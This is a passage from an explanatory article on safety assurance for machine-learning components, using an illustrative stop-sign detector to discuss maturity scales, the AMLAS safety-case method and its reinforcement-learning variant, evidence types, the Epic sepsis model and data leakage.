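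The result then depends on whether the required levels are right. The hurricane study required only level 1 in every category, and since level 1 includes work with no verification or validation, no study could have failed. That did little harm in a research exercise, but it would matter for a car. Required levels that are too high waste money. Blattnig and colleagues estimate that bringing the hurricane study up to level 3 would most likely have added 25% to the effort. Better control of software versions would have taken little effort and helped a lot, while formal quality assurance and an external review would have at least doubled the work on those items for little benefit.

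Breck and colleagues likewise recommend setting a separate limit on test results, such as an error below 5%, for each important part of the data. For the stop-sign detector, these parts could be dry roads, heavy rain and night.

### Reporting the whole profile

The remaining option is to show the approver all the levels and let her judge. In PCMM, each element gets its own score, which Swiler and Knupp compare with a target. Hills and colleagues say that a main goal of the exercise is to communicate accurately and transparently what a simulation can do.

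NASA now works this way too. Its current standard has five factors for a model's development and six for the results of a particular use, and project managers must report both sets to decision makers. NASA says that comparing or combining the levels of different factors "should be avoided", this time because the factors are largely independent. In the accompanying handbook, NASA (2026) asks for a table or graph of the levels, with any required levels, a summary of the evidence, and a note on what part the assessors played in the model's development or use. Programme management and NASA's Technical Authority decide together what is acceptable, and the Technical Authority must also approve any departures from the standard.

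A full profile is useful only if the approver can take it in. Blattnig and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people can hold only five to nine separate judgements in mind, so they kept their scale to seven categories. NASA's eleven factors exceed that range, though dividing them into two charts helps.

A chart can also lead readers to combine the levels unintentionally. NASA offers both bar charts and radar plots. In a radar plot, each element has its own axis from the centre, and a line joins the levels into a polygon. Many readers will judge the plot by the polygon's area. With the axes in the order data, testing, uncertainty, monitoring, the detector's polygon has an area of 3. Swapping testing and uncertainty reduces the area to 2, although the levels stay the same. Side-by-side bars don't have this problem.

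### When people want one number

A single rating can help a buyer choosing between a dozen products, a director with five minutes for each project, or a team checking its progress before a deadline. The Open-Source Maturity Model, which Alshareef et al. describe, serves such buyers. It scores several elements of a software product, weights them and calculates a total, all within two weeks. *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), from the industry group SmartSE, proposes an overall "M&S Credibility Level" (for modelling and simulation) to link simulation engineers with the managers who rely on their work.

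An overall rating is also useful when one model's output becomes another's input. In NASA's 2008 scale, input data from another simulation could earn level 3 if that simulation had an overall rating above 3.0, and level 4 if the rating was above 3.5. But the faults of the overall rating then affected the next assessment too. Data from a model that scored 4 on seven factors and 1.3 on verification would not have qualified for either level, even if the verification score was low only because nobody had asked a vendor for test records.

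Required levels meet most of these needs. Suppose the carmaker requires at least level 2 for data, testing and uncertainty, and at least level 1 for monitoring. Model A fails on monitoring, despite its higher mean, and Model B passes. The director only needs to be told "pass" or "fail, on monitoring". NASA's handbook similarly recommends that a report end by stating whether the results are credible enough for their actual use, and that it include any dissenting technical opinions.

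To track progress toward a deadline, the team can count the elements that still fall short. Its detector, rated 2, 2, 1 and 0, falls short on two, uncertainty and monitoring. Once the engineers switch on the monitoring checks in the test cars and review them, only uncertainty will remain. The count doesn't depend on the labels given to the levels, but it also doesn't show how much work is left, since the last element may take longer than all the others together.

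A profile is less useful than a single number for ranking models. Suppose there is also a model C with levels 3, 2, 2, 1. It passes, as B does, but it is better than B on data and worse on monitoring. Both have a mean of 2, and ranking by the minimum puts B first, but neither rule accounts for whether this buyer values the extra level of data more than the extra level of monitoring. She can decide that herself, preferably before she sees the bids, or treat both models as good enough and choose the cheaper one.

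## How AMLAS builds a safety argument for a learned component

A maturity profile doesn't show whether the detector meets SR1. A safety argument has to address that question directly, and AMLAS sets out the steps for building one, in order. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the first version in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson and colleagues revised it in 2025 and used the stop-sign detector to illustrate each step. They didn't build the detector, so its test results below are illustrative rather than measured.

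AMLAS has six stages. In each one, developers and safety engineers produce documents, which the safety case author uses to fill the blanks in an argument pattern. Together, the completed patterns form the safety case for the component. The work runs alongside development, and the team may return to an earlier stage after a poor result. The process also produces a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, counts 34 items, and the labels in the 2025 version of AMLAS go up to 36.

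In the table, "model" means the trained network itself, and "component" means the model running on its computer.

| Stage | What goes in | What the team does | Main documents | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The system's safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Decides which requirements fall to the component | Requirements allocated to the component | The component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment |
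| 2. Requirements | The allocated requirements; system and environment descriptions | Translates them into measurable requirements on the model and checks the translation | Requirements on the model; results of the check | The translation is valid, and the model satisfies the result |
| 3. Data | Requirements on the model | States what the data must be like, gathers three data sets and checks them | Data requirements and their justification; the data; a log of how the team made them; results of the check | The data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model |
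| 4. Learning | Requirements on the model; development data; internal test data | Trains candidate models, tests them and selects one | The model; a development log; internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | The model; its requirements; verification data | Tests the model independently and, where possible, proves some of its properties | Verification results; justification of the verification data | The model satisfies each requirement |
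| 6. Deployment | The model; system and environment descriptions; hardware specification | Checks assumptions about the hardware and tests the integrated component | A log of assumptions; a validation report; integration test results | The component still satisfies its allocated requirements inside the system |

### Scoping, and the assumption underneath

For the detector, stage 1 produces SR1, SR2 and SR3. None of them is specific to neural networks, and a conventional program in the same role would have to meet all three. The engineers consider the whole car when they allocate these requirements. If the car also carried a reliable map of stop signs, for example, the requirements on the detector could be less demanding. A human supervisor can also make them less demanding, but Hawkins and colleagues want the engineers to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output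 too readily.

The top claim depends on the pattern's assumption A1.1, that the system safety process has identified the right requirements for the component. In every later stage the team tests the detector against SR1 to SR3 or against something derived from them. If the 80 metres in SR1 is too short for the car's speed, good evidence in all six stages won't make the car safe. The support for A1.1 belongs in the safety case for the whole car, so the manager should ask for that safety case before she relies on the detector's.

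Later work can still expose a mistake in A1.1. AMLAS requires a detailed safety analysis of the model's outputs, and the engineers must report any new failure modes to the people who analyse the hazards of the whole system. But this only helps if somebody notices the failure mode during development.

### From SR1, SR2 and SR3 to MLR1 and MLR2

In stage 2, developers restate the requirements as properties they can measure on the model's output, because they can't train a network directly on a phrase like "any stop sign on the planned path". AMLAS calls for at least two types of requirement. Performance requirements set a score that the model must reach, and robustness requirements set the range of conditions in which it must still reach that score.

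MLR1, the performance requirement, is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 on stop signs. To calculate this, testers compare each box from the detector with the box a person drew. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels square and the detector's box is the same size but 4 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 36 × 40 = 1,440 pixels and cover 44 × 40 = 1,760, so the ratio is about 0.82. Testers count a detection as correct if the ratio is above a chosen limit, often 0.5.

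Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. A detector that accepts less certain detections finds more of the real signs but usually reports more false ones. Average precision summarises the precision over the whole range of recall, and a perfect detector scores 1. Mean average precision is the average of this score over several classes of object.

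MLR1 therefore combines missed signs (SR1), false signs (SR2) and badly placed boxes (SR3) in a single number, and the author has to justify that 0.90 is high enough to meet all three requirements. This is difficult partly because SR3 is in metres and the overlap of boxes is in pixels. Paterson and colleagues propose calculating real distances from the video to relate the two.

MLR2, the robustness requirement, demands the same score under stated ranges of conditions:

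- rain and fog, each at four levels from none to high;
- glare, either absent or at an angle of 0, 30 or 60 degrees;
- normal, bright or dark ambient light;
- signs with none, 10% or 50% of their surface hidden;
- signs with no damage, minor damage or severe damage.

Together, these make 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Domain experts choose the features and ranges, and the author must justify the choice. Words such as "high" also need a measurable meaning, perhaps visibility in metres for fog, before anyone can test them.

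The team can check the translation by having experts review it, or by simulating a car whose detector meets MLR1 and MLR2 and seeing whether the car drives safely through a set of scenarios. The simulation is the more thorough check because it shows how the car behaves when the detector makes mistakes that MLR1 and MLR2 allow.

### Four properties of the data

Unrepresentative data should come to light in stage 3. The team writes data requirements under four headings, gathers the data, and then checks them against what it wrote. For the detector, Paterson and colleagues give these examples:

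| Property | Meaning | Requirement | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the environment and equipment in which the component will work | DR1: images are representative of those from the car's camera. DR2: all signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | Shows that its own camera has the same resolution and comparable performance; removes images of signs that the UK doesn't use |
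| Completeness | The data cover the conditions in the robustness requirement | DR5: there are samples for each viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 | Counts the images for each condition, finds too little heavy rain and adds synthetic images |
| Balance | Each class has enough samples | DR4: every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples | Merges rare wildlife warnings into one class; drops surplus speed-limit signs |
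| Accuracy | Measurements and labels are correct | DR3: each box contains the whole stop sign, including any hidden part | Trains the labellers; checks a random sample of boxes |

An author with these records can show which gaps the team looked for, how large it found them to be, and what it did about them. For example, the engineers discovered the shortage of images with heavy rain because they had listed rain as a condition in MLR2, recorded the level of rain in every image, and counted the images at each level.

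The number of combinations grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues describe a detector for 43 types of sign that must handle seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. They accept that completeness is impossible for most practical systems and ask the team to identify the gaps and explain why they don't matter. With only 100 images for each of its 1,728 combinations, the stop-sign detector would need 172,800 images of stop signs, and DR4 would require as many images of every other sign.

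A data set with equal numbers in every class may still be unbalanced in some other way. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients. Similarly, the detector's data could have equal numbers of every sign and still show nearly all the stop signs in daylight.

Label accuracy depends heavily on how people agree on a label. In a study of retinal images that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote. The requirement's wording also matters. DR3 requires the box to contain the sign but doesn't limit the box's size, so a box around half the street would pass. Hawkins and colleagues set a limit in their own pedestrian example, where the detector's boxes may be at most 10% larger in any dimension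 than the smallest box that contains the pedestrian.

The argument about data is meant only to show that the data make it possible to develop a model that meets its safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone can't guarantee that a model will meet them.

Even this claim is only as good as the data requirements. Germany drives on the right and the UK on the left, so the German images will mostly show stop signs on the opposite side of the road from where they stand in the UK. The team can remove every sign that the UK doesn't use, fully satisfy DR2, and still train the detector on the wrong street layout. A reviewer who checks the images only against DR2 will miss this, though one who asks more generally how they differ from British roads will probably notice it.

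Synthetic rain raises a similar problem. AMLAS allows it where real images are too scarce, or too dangerous to collect, if the team shows that the difference between simulated and real conditions doesn't matter. But Paterson and colleagues also allow synthetic images in the verification data. If both teams use the same software to add rain, a good test result may only mean that the detector can see through that software's rain. The manager should therefore ask for at least some real frames from wet British roads.

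### Training the model, then trying to break it

In stage 4 the team chooses YOLO, a widely used type of object detector, and starts from a network that an automated truck used for a similar purpose. Training involves chance, so each run gives a different model, and several meet the requirements on the internal test data. The team plots missed signs against false detections and discards any model that another one beats on both counts. To choose among the rest, it has to judge how bad it is to miss a sign in one frame compared with detecting one that isn't there. The team records its choice and reasons in the development log.

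Verification provides the direct support for the claims that the model meets MLR1 and MLR2. The patterns for data and learning are attached to the side of the MLR1 claim, at what GSN calls assurance claim points, and give reasons for confidence in how the team made the model.

For stage 5, the developers must never see the verification data. If they saw an image that the model gets wrong, they could train a model to handle that image without fixing the general weakness. Hawkins and colleagues want the testers to be more independent of the developers when the model is more critical, so a separate team or even a separate organisation may have to run the tests. The testers look for realistic ways to make the model fail. For the detector, they add images from the extremes of each range and images of difficult combinations that seldom appear in ordinary driving data, such as a partly hidden sign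 in fog and low light.

Verifiers deliberately collect hard cases, so Paterson and colleagues say that verification data need not be balanced or complete. But their own pattern for data claims balance and completeness for all three data sets together. An author who fills in the pattern should write separate data requirements for the verification set to avoid contradicting herself. Because of the hard cases, a score on this set also does not estimate how often the detector will miss a sign on the road.

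The verifiers give fog extra testing because the car's sensors work poorly in it. They increase the simulated fog until the mean average precision drops below 0.90. In the illustration by Paterson and colleagues, this happens at 0.5 on the fog model's scale. If the thickest fog in normal operation stays below 0.5, this result supports the argument that the detector is robust to fog. However, someone must first establish what 0.5 corresponds to on a real road, which the illustration doesn't cover.

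### The compressed model

By stage 6 the team has verified the model, but the car will run a compressed version of it. The engineers trained the network with the software library TensorFlow, and the car's computer needs TensorFlow Lite, which compresses the weights. The computer matches the specification, so checking the hardware alone would reveal no problem. The team therefore repeats the verification tests on the car's computer with the compressed model.

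Suppose compression lowers the model's score from 0.91 to 0.89. The model now fails MLR1, so the team has to go back, perhaps to train a smaller network that loses less in compression. Even with a score of 0.90, the author would still have to translate the results from average precision into missed frames, false signs and metres, because the claim in stage 6 is about SR1 to SR3. AMLAS requires the team to repeat this stage whenever it updates the component.

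Stage 6 differs between versions of AMLAS, so authors should check which one they are following. The 2021 version, by Hawkins and colleagues, centres on a log of the model's likely errors and on a system design that tolerates them. For example, a car might keep a pedestrian in its records when the detector misses him for a few frames, since people don't suddenly disappear. The 2025 version centres on the log of deployment assumptions and adds a written plan for the integration tests. Both versions call for monitoring during operation.

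### Uses inside and outside the declared scope

AMLAS is mainly for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and stops learning before release. The wildfire-alert case fits this scope. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and Donnell, 2023) applies all six stages to learned components on small satellites. The satellite itself detects active fires and alerts emergency services on the ground, according to the University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*. The argument centres on two hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm, which correspond closely to SR1 and SR2. On the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page, the space company Craft Prospect says it first used AMLAS on a simulated wildfire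 mission. This is evidence that a company can work through the method, but not that the alerts are dependable in a real fire season.

Other users have applied AMLAS outside its scope. Paterson and colleagues describe its application to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. The system learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward. Stages 1 and 2 of AMLAS were the hardest because clinicians, developers and safety engineers first had to agree on what an unsafe treatment was.

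*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) has since adapted the method as AMLAS-RL. The biggest change is in stage 3. A program that learns by trial and error has no fixed set of labelled examples, because what it sees next depends on what it does. The three data sets therefore become three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. The four data properties now apply largely to the simulator and the way the team uses it. Accuracy requires the simulator to reproduce the real dynamics, completeness requires it to cover the operating environment, and relevance requires it to supply inputs like those of the real sensors. Balance requires the training plan to bring the program back to important situations often enough.

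The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out. It receives a reward for getting closer to the goal, a small penalty for each step in an unsafe zone, and a large penalty for hitting an obstacle. The verification plan, which the developers can't see, includes trials that start close to the obstacle.

| Measure | Required | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials near the obstacle |
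|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Missions that end in a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' tests but failed two requirements near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to stage 3. This is a good demonstration of independent verification, but some of the results are less conclusive than they look. With 250 trials, the 95% margin of error on 57.6% is about 6 percentage points, so the shortfall from 60% could be chance. The developers' pass at 60.2% could also be chance, since its margin is about 3 points. The requirement on unsafe zones limits the time in every mission, but the results give only averages, and many missions could take more than 20 steps even though the average is 15.5.

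The verifiers also checked the requirements on a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle. The codes for "reached the goal" and "collided" are swapped in the published formulas, so the formula for the first requirement, as printed, specifies a collision in at least 60% of missions. This is probably a misprint, because the reported results agree with the ordinary trials. AMLAS tries to prevent such errors by calling for a written justification that each formal property matches the requirement behind it.

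The reward function belongs to stage 4, but it also affects the data properties in stage 3 because it influences which situations the program explores. This overlap between the stages remains an open question, which Imrie and colleagues plan to study using a physical robot.

### Patterns for newer kinds of model

Some driving systems now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produce driving actions. This adds a hazard that the stop-sign detector doesn't have, because a passenger can tell the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, offer two argument patterns for such systems. The first is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions in each driving situation, such as crossing an intersection, changing lanes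 or overtaking. A car that refused every instruction would satisfy this pattern without taking passengers anywhere, so the second is for arguing that the car carries out suitable instructions. Ordinary hazard analysis lists only harmful events, so Yu and colleagues had to add "safe events" to support the second argument.

Yu and colleagues filled in both patterns for SimLingo, a research system that drives in the CARLA simulator, and the top claim is explicitly about that setting. The exercise shows how to structure the argument, but it does not show how reliably SimLingo refuses a dangerous instruction. A car that takes instructions from the public will also need patterns for ambiguous and deliberately hostile instructions, which Yu and colleagues leave to future work.

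Generative models are even further from the scope of AMLAS, and Paterson and colleagues say such models are not their main concern. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the older patterns don't fit them. Developers often discover what a generative model can do only after training it, so they can't list its failure modes in advance. Testers may have no agreed correct answer to compare an output with, whereas a person drew a box on every frame in the stop-sign data. An outside supplier may also change the model without notice, which would invalidate the checks in stage 6.

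Lee and colleagues propose patterns for these situations, using a government system that evaluates tenders as their case study. One pattern, for cases where no correct answer exists, is to argue that the system is no worse than the process it replaces. This claim is easier to make than a claim that the system is safe, but it is weaker because the old process may never have been assessed.

### What the AMLAS authors leave open

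Paterson and colleagues say that published studies give some evidence that teams can apply AMLAS in several sectors, mostly to supervised learning. They are running further case studies to find out whether AMLAS is feasible and produces a clear safety case. They also want larger trials in real deployments, tools and guidance for particular industries, and versions for other types of learning.

They list three questions that remain open even for a component like the detector. The first is how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements, which applies directly to the 0.90 in MLR1. The second is how to ensure the requirements and verification evidence stay valid throughout the component's life. The third is how to justify the desired properties of the data from a safety point of view. For example, the team can count the detector's frames of heavy rain and add more, but AMLAS gives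 no way to calculate how many would be enough.

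## Careful process and correct behaviour as evidence

The safety manager can have two reasons to trust the stop-sign detector. One is that its developers worked carefully, so the detector is probably sound. Records of reviews, training and version control support this reason and are called process evidence. The other is that somebody observed the detector behaving correctly, or proved that it would under stated conditions. Test results and proofs are called product evidence.

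Maturity scales such as PCMM rely on process evidence, while safety arguments also use evidence of the model's behaviour. In the learning stage of AMLAS, the claim that development was sufficient is supported by the model's results on the internal test data and by a claim about the development approach. Paterson and colleagues divide the claim about the approach into three, about the type of model, its parameters and the development process, and support all three with the same development log. The argument for choosing YOLO therefore depends on the developers' own account of why they chose it.

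### Maturity levels and software defects

The Capability Maturity Model came from comparing good and bad results. In an interview for TechTarget's *CMMI*, the model's co-author Bill Curtis recalls that IBM's senior managers asked Watts Humphrey what separated the company's great development centres from those in trouble. Humphrey concluded that the great ones had a better process. The model's five levels are, in ascending order, ad hoc work, repeatable processes, defined standards with mandatory training, measurement, and continuous improvement.

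Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 software products from one large firm and found that higher process maturity went with higher quality. The better quality saved more effort than the extra discipline required.

In a more detailed study, *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) followed twenty years of development of an inventory system with 7.7 million lines of code, while the organisation rose from maturity level 1 to level 5. They analysed 6,190 defects found before the customer accepted the software and 1,355 found in use, and called a defect severe if it crashed the system or made one of its functions fail. About 60% of the defects were severe. For a project near the average, one more maturity level was associated with a drop in the probability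 that a defect was severe of about 3 percentage points for defects found before acceptance and about 14 points for those found in use.

The benefit depended on the project. These are the estimated shares of severe defects before acceptance:

| Project | At level 1 | At level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| High complexity | 65.8% | 45.4% |
| Low complexity | 61.3% | 60.2% |
| Large | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| Clear requirements | 64.0% | 46.6% |
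| Ambiguous requirements | Little difference between the levels | |

The outcome is the share of severe defects, which can fall without any improvement in the software. If a team finds 60 severe defects among 100, and better reviews then find 30 more cosmetic ones, the share drops from 60% to 46%. Harter and colleagues rely on earlier studies for the claim that the total number of defects also falls. They also cite a Hewlett-Packard improvement programme that cut defect density by a factor of six in nine years but cut critical and serious defects only by a factor of 2.5, so severe defects probably became a larger share of those that remained.

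The maturity level mostly rose with time, apart from a brief fall from 3 to 2 in the thirteenth year, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that improved over the two decades. Harter and colleagues found no significant effect from team experience, staff turnover, team size or the number of releases, and the programming language stayed the same throughout, but other things may have changed. The defects come from several dozen projects, and all the defects in a project share one maturity score, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of defects. A project that spent half its time at level 2 and half at level 3 scores 2.5, and the analysis treats every step between levels as equal.

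Both results may come from the same organisation. An earlier paper by Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan describes 12 years of data from the systems integration division of an information technology company, and the inventory system also came from such a division. Shah, Morisio and Torchiano examined 61 projects in *The impact of process maturity on defect density* (2012) and noted that few empirical studies support the common assumption that a more structured process delivers a better product. The evidence justifies some confidence in conventional software built with a mature process, particularly on large projects with clear requirements, but it isn't enough to calculate a defect rate from a maturity level.

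### The argument inside an avionics standard

Aviation relies heavily on process evidence. Its main software standard, DO-178C, sets objectives for planning, requirements, coding, testing and record-keeping. Which objectives apply depends on the software's level, from A, the most critical, to E, which has no objectives. Engineers set the level in a system-wide safety process separate from DO-178C, based on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. The levels of a maturity scale instead grade the work done.

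DO-178C seldom explains why meeting its objectives should make software acceptable. In *Explicate ’78* (2018), C. Michael Holloway and Patrick Graydon of NASA's Langley Research Center reconstructed the missing reasoning for the US Federal Aviation Administration and drew it as an argument in a notation close to GSN. They kept to the standard's wording, speculated as little as possible, and judged the argument only after they finished it.

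For Level D, the argument has two parts:

- The main argument concludes that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Its reasons are that the software's high-level requirements properly refine what the system needs from it, and that the executable code satisfies them.
- The confidence argument gives reasons to trust the evidence for the main argument. It covers planning, checks on the verification work, control of versions, quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority.

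Most of the process evidence belongs in the confidence argument. Good version control gives the approver reason to believe that a test report describes the code on the aircraft, though it doesn't make that code correct. All the differences between Levels B and A concern confidence, including which checks someone independent must do.

Holloway and Graydon also found that many steps had no stated justification. For example, neither the standard nor its supporting documents explain why three particular checks on the high-level requirements are enough at Level D, so the reconstruction includes this only as an assertion. The committee behind the standard had tried to write a full rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but disagreed about the reasons, and even more about why an objective applied at one level and not another.

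The main argument also infers that software is safe from the fact that it is correct. Holloway and Graydon accept this inference in aviation because the separate safety process supplies the requirements and examines any that the software developers add. A company that adopted DO-178C without such a process would lack that justification.

The reconstruction shows that a process standard contains an argument people can examine and dispute, but not that following the standard prevents accidents. Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that aviation software has a good safety record, but that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software "work", or even what "work" means.

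### Why careful work shows less about a learned component

From Level C upwards, DO-178C requires developers to refine high-level requirements into low-level ones and check the source code against the low-level ones. A reviewer can then trace a line of code to the requirement it serves. The stop-sign detector has the requirements MLR1 and MLR2, but directly below them is a network with a great many weights, and nobody can match an individual weight to a requirement.

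*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes training data as replacing a detailed specification. Established software methods can still find errors such as a division by zero or a faulty pointer in the programs that train and run the model. They are poorly suited to finding errors that come from the trained model's limitations, such as those caused by a shortage of suitable examples.

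The inventory-system study supports the same conclusion. When requirements were ambiguous, maturity made little difference to the severity of defects found before acceptance, and a requirement expressed mainly through examples leaves much unspecified. This is only an analogy, because none of those projects involved a learned component. Harter and colleagues also found no significant effect of ambiguity on the benefit of maturity for defects found in use.

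Product evidence has a difficulty of its own. Burton starts from an ideal condition: for every input i, if the assumptions A(i) hold, then the output must satisfy the guarantees G. For the detector, A would cover the permitted weather and roads, and G would require it to find the sign. Nobody can prove this for every possible frame, so Burton replaces it with a condition on probability:

P(the output satisfies G, given that A holds) ≥ the acceptance level

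The probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs in operation, which nobody knows exactly, so testers estimate it from the failure rate in a sample. Suppose the detector misses the sign in 3% of ordinary frames and 20% of frames with heavy rain. If heavy rain makes up 2% of the test frames, the overall miss rate is 0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 20% = 3.3%, and the detector meets the 95% requirement in SR1. On a route where heavy rain makes up 15% of the frames, the rate is 0.85 × 3% + 0.15 × 20% = 5.6%, and the same detector does not meet the requirement. Even if the developers kept the test frames strictly separate from the training frames, the measured rate would be too low for this route, because both sets came from the same mostly dry roads.

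Burton distinguishes four categories of evidence: measured failure rates, studies of particular weaknesses in the model, the effectiveness of safeguards during operation, and measures taken during design. He expects that one category alone will usually not be enough. The design measures include choosing suitable training data and a suitable type of model, and process evidence records decisions of this sort. Burton wants measured failure rates and studies of weaknesses to confirm that these measures worked. A log showing that the team balanced its training data is therefore a reason to expect good results in rain, but the team still has to measure them.

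### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that alerts staff to patients who are likely to develop sepsis. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the first version on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when researchers at the University of Michigan's health system, Michigan Medicine, published what they described as the first independent validation.

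*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients, with sepsis occurring in 7% of the hospitalisations. The study measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). Wong, Otles and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63 at Michigan.

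Different patients are only one possible reason for the gap. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the study's researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The Michigan researchers also left out scores that came after a clinician had already intervened. A warning at that stage may be accurate, but it comes too late to be of much use. Epic could therefore have measured its model correctly and still have told hospitals little about whether it would help them. Epic's information was also hard to check. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the researchers complained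 that performance documents were confidential and had not been peer reviewed.

Results at some other hospitals also differed from Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations of the first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison in which the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients.

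Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic now trains the model on local data, which addresses the difference between hospitals. The model also learns to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, which addresses the dispute over billing codes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92.

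That is a clear improvement, but the study also found large differences between institutions, many alerts, and a low positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct). A model with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms when the condition is uncommon. If 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 80% of them and 15% of the rest, it will raise 56 correct alerts and about 140 false ones. The study advises each hospital to validate the model locally and plan how staff will handle false alerts.

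### Skipped activities and leaked test data

Epic's case is a reason to demand product evidence from the place where a component will be used. But some failures make product evidence look better than it should, and an approver may find them only by asking how the team did its work.

Data leakage is the clearest example. A car's camera records many nearly identical frames of each stop sign. If the team divides the frames at random, frames of the same sign end up in both the training data and the test data. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 test frames show signs from the training data, and the detector finds the sign in 398 of them. The other 600 frames show new signs, and it finds the sign in 558 of those, or 93%. The team reports the combined result of 95.6%, so the detector appears to meet SR1 even though it fails to meet it on new signs.

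Repeating the test on the same 1,000 frames would give 95.6% again. A reviewer who reads how the team divided the frames can spot the mistake immediately, and the team can correct it by keeping all frames from one location in the same data set. To prevent leakage, Paterson and colleagues make the independence of verification a separate claim in their argument pattern, so the manager can ask for evidence of it in addition to the test results.

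Repeated attempts can also distort a result. Suppose a detector's true success rate is 94.5%, just short of SR1. It has about one chance in four of scoring 95% or more on 1,000 independent frames. If the team tests ten models with the same true rate and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 94%. The report on a passing model may be accurate, so the manager needs a log of all ten attempts to know that she should ask for a fresh test.

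The same applies to ordinary record-keeping. If nobody labels the versions of the model, a test report may describe last month's network. If nobody tracks reported problems, the team may forget that a tester saw the detector miss signs in fog. Holloway and Graydon find this reasoning behind DO-178C's rules on configuration management, and it applies almost unchanged to learned components because it doesn't depend on a specification of the code. A maturity assessor who asks for the records would notice that they are missing, which a tester who receives only the finished model would not.

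## Finding wrong or missing safety requirements

The detector can still be dangerous if its requirements are wrong or incomplete, even when the team has kept its data sets apart, logged every attempt and tested the right version of the model. Ordinary testing is a poor way to find these faults. It checks the component against its written requirements, so it exposes requirements that the component fails to meet, but not requirements that are missing or that don't control the hazard even when met.

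| Fault | Example for the detector | Result of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet requirement | It finds the sign in 90% of frames, and SR1 demands 95% | Fail |
| Wrong requirement | It finds the sign in 96% of frames within 80 metres, but the car is too fast to stop in 80 metres | Pass |
| Missing requirement | It takes two seconds to process a frame, and no requirement limits the time | No test |

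The slow detector is a realistic worry because SR1, SR2 and SR3 contain no time limit. At 70 km/h the car travels about 39 metres in two seconds. That leaves 41 of the 80 metres for braking, but the earlier rough estimate was that the car needs 63. A tester who compares each frame's output with its labels would still find every box in the right place. A real project would presumably add a time limit, but someone would first have to notice that it was missing.

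### A detector that meets MLR1 and fails SR1

MLR1 demands a mean average precision of at least 0.90 on stop signs. Take 1,000 frames with a stop sign within 80 metres. The detector finds the sign in 920 of them and reports no false signs. In the other 80 it finds nothing, however uncertain a detection the team is willing to accept. Precision is therefore 1 up to a recall of 0.92, and the remaining 0.08 contributes nothing:

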